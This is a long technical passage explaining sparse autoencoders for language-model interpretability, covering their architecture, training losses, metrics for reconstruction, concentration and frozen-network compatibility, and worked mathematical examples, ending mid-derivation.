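# Information preservation, sparse concentration and frozen-network compatibility in sparse autoencoders for language models

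## What a sparse autoencoder does inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger one. It takes the vector that a language model has computed for a piece of text, converts it into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero entries. Researchers hope that a person can attach a meaning to those entries, which is seldom possible with the numbers in the original vector. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its output.

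### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, the activation. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is still a common test bed for SAEs, an activation has 768 numbers. Layers of a transformer, the standard architecture, do not overwrite this vector. They add to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and with the inputs to each block left out, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

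$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds after drawing on other tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what its feed-forward part adds after working on each token alone. The running sum is the residual stream. Later layers have no other access to what earlier layers worked out, so anyone who alters the stream at layer 8 alters the input of everything after it.

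A neuron is a single coordinate inside a layer, and most neurons do not stand for just one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model holds more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations, and the activation extends further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle implies that some neurons must respond to several features.

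In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how the packing works in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features packed this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and the network must filter that out or tolerate the error. Interference stays low if features rarely occur together, and a space of several hundred dimensions has room for a huge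 number of almost perpendicular directions.

Another reason not to interpret single coordinates in the residual stream is that its coordinate axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could apply any invertible transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons (neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts) can arise even when a model has enough neurons to represent each concept separately, and that methods like the SAE can find interpretable directions even without superposition. Interpretable SAE output is therefore weak evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that motivated SAEs. Whether or not superposition occurs, it makes sense to ask whether information survives an SAE and whether the model can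 still run on the SAE's output.

### From activation to code and back

If an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, then it should be possible to learn the list from many examples. That was the reasoning of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early application to language models with activations of 512 and 1,024 numbers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gave the architecture in the form

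$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the activation $x$ and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent, where a latent is one coordinate of the new, longer vector. This gives each latent a score for how well the activation matches its row. The encoder then adds a learned bias to each score, and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. The resulting vector $z$ is the code.

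The second equation is the decoder. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction in the original space. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value in the code, then adds back the offset to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Much of the literature calls latents "features", which blurs the difference between a direction the language model uses and a coordinate the SAE learned.

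An SAE has many more latents than its input has dimensions, but only a few are active on each token. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) used 16,384 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. On average, about 32 of them, or one in 512, are active per token. This average is called L0. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents and was used on GPT-4.

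Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small over a great many activations. The standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Neither term refers to meaning or to what the rest of the language model does with the activation.

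The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, is used in place of the number of active latents because a count gives no useful gradient for training. The penalty also causes shrinkage, meaning that active latents come out too small. If an activation lies along a single latent's direction with strength $a$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent is too small by $\lambda/2$ every time it fires. Halving a latent and doubling its decoder column also halves that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one.

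Later rules got rid of shrinkage by separating the choice of latents from their size:

- TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted for language models, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, and the loss is squared error (in practice with a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing).
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pools a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the $nk$ highest scores in the pool. A token may then use one latent or more than 80. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the pool, so that the code of a token no longer depends on its neighbours in the batch.
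- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes scores above it unchanged and zeroes everything below. Its penalty is the actual count of active latents, with an approximate slope so that the thresholds can learn.

A threshold can remove false activations without shrinking true ones. Suppose a latent scores 5 when its feature is present and 1 when it is absent. Plain ReLU keeps both values, so the latent is active in both cases. Lowering the bias by 1 removes the false activation but also reduces the true one to 4. A threshold of 2 removes the false activation and leaves the true one at 5.

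### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

An SAE is separate from the language model, which runs without it. To test whether the model can use the SAE's reconstructions, researchers run the model on a text up to the chosen layer, pass each token's activation through the SAE, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers compute their predictions as usual. Those layers form the frozen network. They keep their original weights, so they cannot adjust to the reconstructions. Researchers then compare the model's next-token predictions with and without the replacement.

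Inserting an SAE can make a language model much worse at predicting text, even when the SAE is good by other standards. Gao and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Three properties, and one token that can lose each

One could want three things from a sparse autoencoder, which Deshpande treats as separate empirical properties. The reconstruction should preserve the information in the activation, so that a simple predictor trained afresh on the reconstructions (a refitted readout) can still recover it. Each concept, meaning a property of the text that people can label, should appear in one latent or a handful. The frozen network should also keep working when it receives the reconstruction. Information preservation (as refitted readouts test it) and compatibility with the frozen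 network are properties of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, while concentration is a property of the code $z$, which the frozen network never receives.

In the French sentence "Le chat dort" ("the cat sleeps"), the token "chat" has the same spelling as an English word, so an activation that also encodes the language helps the model predict the next word. To use invented numbers, the activation might contain an "animal" direction at strength 3 and a perpendicular "French" direction at strength 1, along with many others.

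The reconstruction may omit the French part entirely. The SAE can use only a limited number of latents at once, and omitting the French direction adds $1^2 = 1$ to the squared error, while omitting the animal direction adds $3^2 = 9$, so an SAE without enough latents for both drops the French part. If nothing else in the reconstruction varies with the language, even a retrained readout cannot recover that information, and later layers cannot use it. Some loss of this kind is normal. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) grant in *Position*, a defence of SAEs as tools for discovery, that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original activation. How much the loss matters depends on the question being studied. Inserting the reconstruction into the model will not reveal the loss if later layers did not use the missing part.

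Now suppose instead that the SAE has no latent for French but has one for French animal nouns, another for French verbs, another for French articles and so on. On "chat" the first of these fires and rebuilds both directions perfectly. A readout on the reconstruction finds the French, and the frozen network gets exactly the input it expects. But a person who wants a single latent to serve as a detector of French will find dozens that each catch a slice. The standard loss encourages this. One combined latent has to reach a strength of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, whereas two separate ones cost $3 + 1 = 4$ under the L1 penalty and take up two places under TopK. (In a related failure called absorption, a general French latent does exist but stays silent wherever a more specific one has taken over its part.)

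A sparse code does not guarantee that each concept is concentrated in a few latents. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token (an L0 of 1) could reconstruct every activation with zero error by giving each point in activation space its own latent. A concept such as "French" would then be spread over an unlimited number of latents.

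In the last failure, the French part is present, and may even be held by a single latent, but in a form that later layers cannot use. Deshpande proves that rotating the whole set of activations does not change what refitted readouts predict, since each readout learns the new directions. A frozen layer cannot do that. Suppose a quarter turn sends the pair (animal 3, French 1) to (−1, 3). A later layer that reads along the old French direction now gets 3 instead of 1. Worse, the English word "cat", at (3, 0), moves to (0, 3) and registers as strongly French. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary only if the next layer's weights can change to undo the transformation, and under insertion those weights stay fixed.

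Squared error would rule out such a drastic rotation, since it puts the reconstruction of "chat" further from the original than an output of zero would. Milder versions of the problem are easy to find. If shrinkage reduces the French strength from 1 to 0.6, a neuron in a later layer that responds only above 0.8 stops responding. A refitted readout can compensate with almost no loss by increasing its weight by two thirds.

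### Trade-off and independence

These properties are independent in the sense that improving one does not guarantee an improvement in another, but this does not mean they trade off. Two properties trade off if, with given means, one can improve only at the other's expense.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that, for a given training method and a fixed number of latents, it is typically impossible to make the code sparser without making the reconstruction worse. The best attainable combinations of sparsity and reconstruction error form a frontier. JumpReLU and TopK both moved this frontier outwards, making lower error possible at the same L0 than with the older ReLU design.

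Reconstruction error and performance after insertion seem more independent of each other. On GPT-2 small, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK still had lower reconstruction error at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, but after insertion it did less damage than JumpReLU only at 16. The two methods probably leave their errors in different places, and later layers are more sensitive to some places than to others. Within a single family, the two measures can be closely related. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between them when they varied only the number of latents at a fixed L0, but it broke when they changed $k$ after training. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that gains in sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably carry over to downstream tasks.

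Two properties can appear to trade off even when they are independent. Suppose a new training method improves refitted readouts but does slightly worse on insertion. The improvement might have caused the loss, or the method might have lacked a loss term that would have protected insertion without making the readouts worse. Comparing a single pair of SAEs cannot distinguish these explanations. Good evidence for a trade-off would be a proof that no SAE of some class can do better on both measures, or a sweep over many settings in which every gain on one comes with a loss on the other. The SAEs in such a sweep must have the same number of latents and the same L0, because an SAE with more latents or a higher L0 can look better on every measure. Bussmann and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons with JumpReLU for using SAEs of quite different sparsity. Conversely, if one SAE beats another on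 both measures with the same number of latents and L0, this shows only that the worse SAE could have been improved on both. The two properties may still conflict among the best achievable SAEs.

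## How the three properties are measured

Determining whether two of these properties conflict requires measuring each one. Papers on SAEs report about a dozen metrics for them, some of which share a name but use different formulas. Most of these metrics can also give good scores when the property they are meant to measure is poor.

### Information in the reconstruction

Activations differ a great deal in size between layers and between models, so a raw squared error means little by itself. Researchers divide it by the size or the variance of the activations, which gives the normalised mean squared error (NMSE):

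$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - c \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation for token $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction, and $c$ is either zero or the average activation. If $c$ is the average, the denominator is the total variance, and $1 - \mathrm{NMSE}$ is the explained variance, or $R^2$.

The French token "chat" from earlier has an activation of (3, 1), and a reconstruction of (3, 0) omits the French part. With $c = 0$, the squared error is 1 and the squared size is 10, so the NMSE is 0.1. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports the ratio of the unsquared lengths, which would be 0.32 here.

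The choice of $c$ can matter even more. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 90 and the activations vary around it with a variance of 10. The mean squared length is then 100, so a squared error of 1 is 1% of the mean squared length but 10% of the variance. The 1% figure overstates how much the latents contribute, because most of the squared length comes from the average, which is the same for every token and which the SAE's learned offset can supply without any latent firing. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the average. Deshpande subtracts a fixed average and then divides by the squared length, which is nearly equivalent.

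A few large activations can also dominate the sum. If one token has a squared size of 1,000 and a squared error of 10, and nine tokens each have a squared size of 10 and a squared error of 5, the NMSE is 55/1,090, or about 5%, even though the error is half the squared size for nine of the ten tokens. Gao and colleagues avoid this by first scaling every activation to length one.

Directions can also dominate it. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a personal research log from 2026, gives an example from Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. Its author trained TopK SAEs with eight active latents per token on a middle layer of two of these models, then inserted the reconstructions into the models and measured the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the model gives the true next token less probability.

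| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Explained variance | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Error length / activation length | 0.509 | 0.576 |
| Rise in loss after insertion | 66% | 76.5% |

The SAE on the larger model has a much higher explained variance only because the activation variance is 18 times as large. Its squared error is almost four times that of the SAE on the smaller model. Most of the larger model's variance lies along a single direction. The logged participation ratio for this layer is 1.177, defined as $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. A ratio this close to 1 means that one direction holds between 85% and 92% of the variance. An SAE that perfectly reconstructed only this direction would have an explained variance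 of at least 0.85. If the SAE in the table reconstructed it perfectly, it missed between a quarter and a half of the remaining variance.

The last row of the table is much weaker evidence. The 95% intervals for the rise in loss overlap heavily (53% to 83% for the small model, 62% to 95% for the large one), and the author trained only one SAE per setting, on just 10 million tokens. When the author retrained the SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, the rise in loss fell from 26.9% to 10.2% on the small model and from 28.6% to 8.0% on the large one, so the large model now had the smaller rise. With eight latents, the author retrained only the small model's SAE, and five times as much data halved the rise in loss. The log therefore does not establish that loss rises more in larger models, but it does show that explained variance and relative error can rank two reconstructions in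 opposite orders.

A comparison within one model gives firmer evidence that reconstruction and loss can diverge, because it is unaffected by differences in variance between models. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs on GPT-2 small that raised the loss by almost the same amount, and one left the activations of later layers much further from the originals than another. To a first approximation, an error $\delta$ changes the loss by $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. If the loss changes by 0.5 per unit in one direction and 0.01 per unit in another, errors of length 1 in those directions contribute equally to NMSE, but the first changes the loss fifty times as much as the second.

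Squared error also does not show which facts about the text survive, which is what refitted readouts are for. One common choice of readout is ridge regression, for which Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, give the standard solution:

$$\hat{w} = \left(A^\top A + \lambda I\right)^{-1} A^\top y$$

The matrix $A$ has one vector per row, $y$ holds the labels (say +1 for French and −1 for English), and $\lambda$ penalises large weights so that the readout does not fit noise. The researcher fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and compares their accuracy on held-out text.

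Accuracy can miss changes in a readout's predictions. Suppose a single coordinate carries the language, at +1 for French and −1 for English, and the penalty $\lambda$ is a tenth of the number of tokens. The readout then predicts ±0.91. If shrinkage reduces the coordinate to ±0.6, a refitted readout predicts ±0.78, because the penalty keeps its weight too small to compensate fully. Accuracy stays at 100% because every sign is still right. Deshpande's readout distortion would detect the change, since it compares predictions, using an operator that maps any set of labels to the readout's predictions.

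A readout's accuracy also needs a baseline. If 90% of the test tokens are English, a readout that always predicts "English" scores 90%. A linear readout covers only labelled concepts that a weighted sum can pick out.

Researchers can fit the readout to the full code $z$ instead of the reconstruction, and the two scores do not mean quite the same thing. Because the decoder is linear, any linear readout of the reconstruction has an exact counterpart on the code:

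$$w \cdot \hat{x} = (W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top w) \cdot z + w \cdot b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

So the code holds at least as much linearly readable information as the reconstruction. It may hold more, because the encoder is not linear. For instance, if a latent fires only above a threshold, a linear readout can directly use whether the threshold was crossed. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so a good score on the full code doesn't guarantee that the concept is readable in what they receive. In practice, the code can also score lower than the reconstruction, because a readout with 16,384 weights overfits more easily than one with 768.

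### Concentration in the code

In symbols, L0 is

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z_i \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z_i \rVert_0$ counts the active latents on token $i$. Three tokens with 1, 5 and 90 active latents have an L0 of 32. The spread behind an average can be wide. Yao and colleagues built an SAE that uses more latents for more complex text, and on example texts for Pythia-160M the number ran from 103 to 394.

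L0 counts the latents that fire on each token, so it does not measure concentration, which depends on how many latents represent a concept. An SAE that splits French among dozens of specific latents can have the same L0 as one with a single general French latent, if only one of the specific latents fires on each token.

#### What a code costs

A low L0 does not even mean that the code is short. To pass a code on to someone who has the decoder, one must first state which latents are active. With 16,384 latents and 32 active, the number of possible sets is

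$$\binom{16384}{32} \approx 2^{330}$$

so naming the set takes about 330 bits before any values are stored. With a million latents (more exactly $2^{20}$) it takes about 522 bits, though L0 is still 32. A wider SAE can thus achieve a lower error at the same L0 partly because each active latent carries more information.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging SAEs by this cost. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to another person. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for every token, so over a large dataset the codes make up nearly all of the cost. For a dictionary of $D$ latents and $B$ bits per value, they bound the description length of one token's code by

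$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The bound is a little loose because it counts bits for the order of the active latents as well as for which ones are active (32 × 14 = 448 bits in the example above, instead of 330). For an open SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues admit, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the raw activation loses nothing.

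At the opposite extreme, they imagine a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. They calculate a description length of 13,993 bits, which looks like a mistake. Naming one of these latents takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits, and their formula adds 7 bits for the value, which makes 2,006. Multiplying by 7 instead of adding 7 gives their figure. Their main point still holds, because at 2,006 bits the code with the lowest possible L0 is longer than the ordinary SAE's, though shorter than the raw activation.

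One rule for choosing an SAE is to set a tolerance for reconstruction error and pick the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet it. In a test on images of handwritten digits, which compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error, the SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser, wider SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

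The rule also gives a reason not to split features without limit. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.2. An SAE with separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" reconstructs the same activations with an L0 of 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But sending each latent's on-or-off state takes 0.94 bits per token with two latents and 0.95 with three. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the three-latent code takes only 0.69 bits, while the two-latent code still takes 0.94, so the rule favours a separate latent for the combination.

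Description length measures economy better than L0 does, but it doesn't measure concentration either. A short code can still spread the concept "French" over many latents. For interpretability, Ayonrinde and colleagues separately require that a person can understand each latent without reference to the others.

#### Probes on a few latents

Measuring concentration directly requires labelled concepts. One method is a $k$-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only $k$ latents to detect a concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, selects the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a linear classifier on those latents, with $k$ set to 1, 2 or 5.

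Gao and colleagues instead train a separate one-latent classifier on every latent and keep the best. They use each latent's value before TopK zeroes all but the largest, so a latent can do well on this test by responding to the concept on tokens where TopK would have zeroed that latent.

Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of French tokens and never on English ones. On a test with 100 French and 100 English tokens, a probe on one latent classifies all the English tokens and 10 of the French ones correctly, for an accuracy of 55%. Accuracy rises to 60% with two latents, 75% with five, and 100% with all ten.

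A low score at small $k$ could mean that the concept is spread across several latents or that the SAE has lost it. Dividing the top-$k$ accuracy by the accuracy on the full code helps to separate these cases. In the example, the full code scores 100%, so the low score at $k = 1$ comes from the spread. The ratio is 0.55, which overstates the concentration because guessing already scores 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both accuracies gives a ratio of 0.1, which matches the one tenth of French that the latent catches. The ratio can also rise because the full code gets worse. If the top-$k$ accuracy stays at 0.72 while the full-code accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

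Another useful ratio is the accuracy of the best $k$ latents divided by that of the best $k$ coordinates of the original activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on individual residual-stream coordinates scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and that all their SAEs did significantly better. An SAE that scored 0.78 would have a ratio of 1.2. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a ratio above 1 shows only that the latents are better detectors than directions nobody would expect to be meaningful. This ratio, too, is more informative after subtracting the score for guessing from both accuracies.

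Different SAEs often get similar probe scores, so noise is a serious problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests five times on one fixed SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how much the scores of two single runs must differ for reseeding to be an unlikely explanation (at the 95% level). With SAEBench's original five datasets, the threshold was 0.035 at $k = 1$ and 0.012 at $k = 5$. With a newer version that uses 113 datasets, it was 0.004 at $k = 1$ and 0.008 at $k = 5$.

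These thresholds account for variation between runs of the test, but not between training runs of the SAE. Chanin also trained four close variants of one architecture from three seeds each. With the original probe at $k = 1$, a different variant scored best for every seed. The newer version distinguished the variants at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, but only weakly. A half-point gain between a single pair of SAEs is therefore weak evidence, even if it exceeds the threshold for repeated runs of the test.

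### Compatibility with the frozen network

The cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss increase is the loss with the reconstruction inserted minus the loss of the intact model. For GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues report a loss of 3.139 for the intact model and an increase of 0.145, to 3.284, for a standard SAE with an L0 of 69. This means the geometric mean of the probability given to the true next token drops from 4.3% to 3.7%.

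Whether 0.145 is a lot is hard to judge in isolation, so many papers convert it to loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\mathrm{ins}}}{H_0 - H_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $H_{\mathrm{ins}}$ the loss after insertion, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation (zero ablation). Karvonen and colleagues use this score in SAEBench, and Mendoza-Smith still used it in 2026. Assume that $H_0$ is 10 for GPT-2 small, which is slightly better than the 10.8 that a uniform guess over its 50,257 tokens would get. Then loss recovered is

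$$\frac{10 - 3.284}{10 - 3.139} = \frac{6.716}{6.861} \approx 97.9\%$$

Gao and colleagues criticise the measure because its baseline is a model that hardly works, which makes the score look nearly perfect. Their largest SAE scored 98.2% even though it reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Zero is also an arbitrary choice of baseline. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence, point out that later parts of a model may rely on the average value of earlier outputs, so they replace each component's output with its average instead of zero. If an average baseline lowered $H_0$ to 5, the same SAE would recover 92.2%. The research log on Pythia uses a different score, one minus the relative rise in loss, which would be 95.4% here. Scores from different papers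 are comparable only if they use the same baseline, but the loss increase can be compared without one.

The loss increase has its own weakness, which is that gains and losses on different tokens can cancel. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 0.5 each, and with the SAE inserted it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the text continues with "Mary", the loss on this token falls by 0.18, although the SAE has disturbed the prediction. Output KL avoids this by comparing the whole distributions. With $p$ for the intact model's probabilities and $q$ for those after insertion, it is

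$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and averaged over the text. In the example it is 0.02. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If real text followed the intact model's probabilities exactly, output KL would equal the expected loss increase.

Deshpande compares two SAEs by the ratio of their output KLs. A ratio of 0.98 means that one SAE distorts the model's output slightly less than the other, but both could still distort it a lot.

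Top-1 agreement is the share of tokens on which the most probable next token stays the same after insertion. It is easy to understand but discards nearly everything else about the prediction. For example, with two candidate tokens, a change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) counts as a disagreement even though its KL is under 0.001, while a change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.55, 0.45) counts as agreement with a KL of 0.29.

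All of these metrics are usually averaged over ordinary text, so a rare failure barely changes them. If one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill and the KL divergence on those tokens is 2, they add only 0.0002 to the average. Researchers therefore also test specific tasks.

For GPT-2 small, a standard task is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

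Accuracy on IOI depends on the prompts and on what counts as correct. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Accuracy after insertion means little without the intact model's accuracy on the same prompts.

Insertion can also weaken the model's preference for the right answer without changing accuracy. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 to 1, the model still prefers the right name, but the odds drop from 35:1 to less than 3:1. Deshpande reports accuracy alongside the absolute error in the logit difference, which would be 2.56 in this example.

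A frozen network can give the same answer without working as it normally does. When Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that usually copy the right name to the output, other heads copied it instead. Braun and colleagues worried that a model with an SAE inserted could produce the same output through different computations, so they also measured the squared error between its activations and the intact model's at every later layer.

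## Mathematical results on what squared error and sparsity leave open

The standard training loss contains only a squared error and a sparsity penalty. These two quantities do not determine the information in the reconstruction, the concentration of each concept or the behaviour of the frozen network, so the three properties need separate measurements. Examples with two tokens or two features are enough to show this. Most of these examples prove only independence. A few prove a trade-off, but only for reconstructions under tight limits.

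### Equal error, different readouts

Ridge regression turns a list of labels, one per token, into a list of predictions. Put the activations of $n$ tokens into a matrix $X$, one per row, and call the list of labels $y$. The predictions are then

$$\hat{y} = K_X\, y, \qquad K_X = X\left(X^\top X + n\lambda I\right)^{-1} X^\top$$

Deshpande calls $K_X$ the prediction operator. It comes from multiplying the ridge solution by $X$, with the penalty written as $n\lambda$ so that its relative strength does not depend on the number of tokens. $K_X$ does not depend on the labels, so the same matrix gives the refitted readout's predictions for any labelling of these tokens, whether the labels separate French from English or are pure noise.

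The reconstructions $\hat{X}$ have a prediction operator of their own. The readout distortion for labels $y$ is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

$$d(y) = \lVert K_X\, y - K_{\hat{X}}\, y \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $X$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda = 0.5$, so $n\lambda = 1$. The readout predicts exactly half of each label because the penalty shrinks its weights. We can compare a reconstruction that makes the first token's activation too long with one that does the same to the second token's.

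| | First token too long | Second token too long |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed activations | (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distortion for labels (1, 0) | 0.037 | 0 |
| Distortion for labels (0, 1) | 0 | 0.037 |

The prediction for the lengthened token rises from 0.5 to $1.5^2/(1.5^2 + 1) \approx 0.692$, and squaring the difference of 0.192 gives the figure of 0.037. Deshpande proves that such a pair exists for every positive $\lambda$. Neither reconstruction is better for all labels, so ranking them requires specifying which labels matter.

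Squared error does not determine the total distortion either. If the first activation is too short by 0.5 instead of too long, the squared error is still 0.25 and L0 is still 1, but the prediction falls to $0.5^2/(0.5^2+1) = 0.2$ and the distortion is 0.09. Here, shortening the activation causes more than twice as much distortion as lengthening it by the same amount.

The example proves independence, but it does not prove a trade-off, because an SAE with the same two latents could have reconstructed both activations perfectly at the same L0. The formula also compares predictions on the same tokens used to fit the readouts, so low distortion on one batch does not guarantee accurate readouts on new text.

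To get a single number from all possible labellings, one has to weight them. Deshpande does this with a task prior, the matrix $\Sigma_y = \mathbb{E}[y y^\top]$, which records which labellings are likely to matter:

$$D^2_{\Sigma_y} = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_y\,(K_X - K_{\hat{X}})^\top (K_X - K_{\hat{X}})\right)$$

If $\Sigma_y$ is the identity, every labelling counts equally (an isotropic prior), and $D^2_I$ is the sum of the squared entries of $K_X - K_{\hat{X}}$. This sum is 0.037 for both reconstructions in the table. Dividing it by 0.5, the same sum for $K_X$ alone, gives a relative distortion of 7.4%. $D^2_I$ is also an upper bound on the distortion of any single readout whose label vector has norm 1.

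This way of comparing representations comes from research on whether two neural networks have learned similar things. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance between two networks as the largest difference between their ridge predictions over all targets of bounded size. However, its formula for computing this distance is a sum over directions, like $D^2_I$, and the sum can be larger than the worst case. If both activations in the example were too long, the worst single labelling would have a distortion of 0.037, but the sum would be 0.074. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several older similarity measures are also averages over linear readouts, as long as the average treats all targets alike. It suggests relaxing that assumption in future work, and a task prior is one way to do so.

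The ridge penalty is essential to the measure. Deshpande computes distortion on groups of 128 tokens, each represented by 768 numbers. Without a penalty, a readout with 768 weights can usually fit any 128 labels exactly, from the original activations or from almost any reconstruction, so the distortion would be close to zero even for a bad reconstruction. Deshpande therefore chooses $\lambda$ so that the trace of $K_X$, roughly the number of labels the readout can fit independently, is a quarter of the number of tokens.

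### Which directions each criterion sacrifices

An SAE with a limited number of active latents has to leave something out. Deshpande works out what would be left out under each criterion in a simpler problem, where the only constraint is that the reconstruction $\hat{X}$ of the whole batch has rank at most $r$.

Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the total squared size of the activations along their $i$-th principal direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by this size and keeps the largest. Leaving out direction $i$ adds $\sigma_i^2$ to the squared error. Deshpande proves that it adds

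$$q_i^2 = \left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + n\lambda}\right)^2$$

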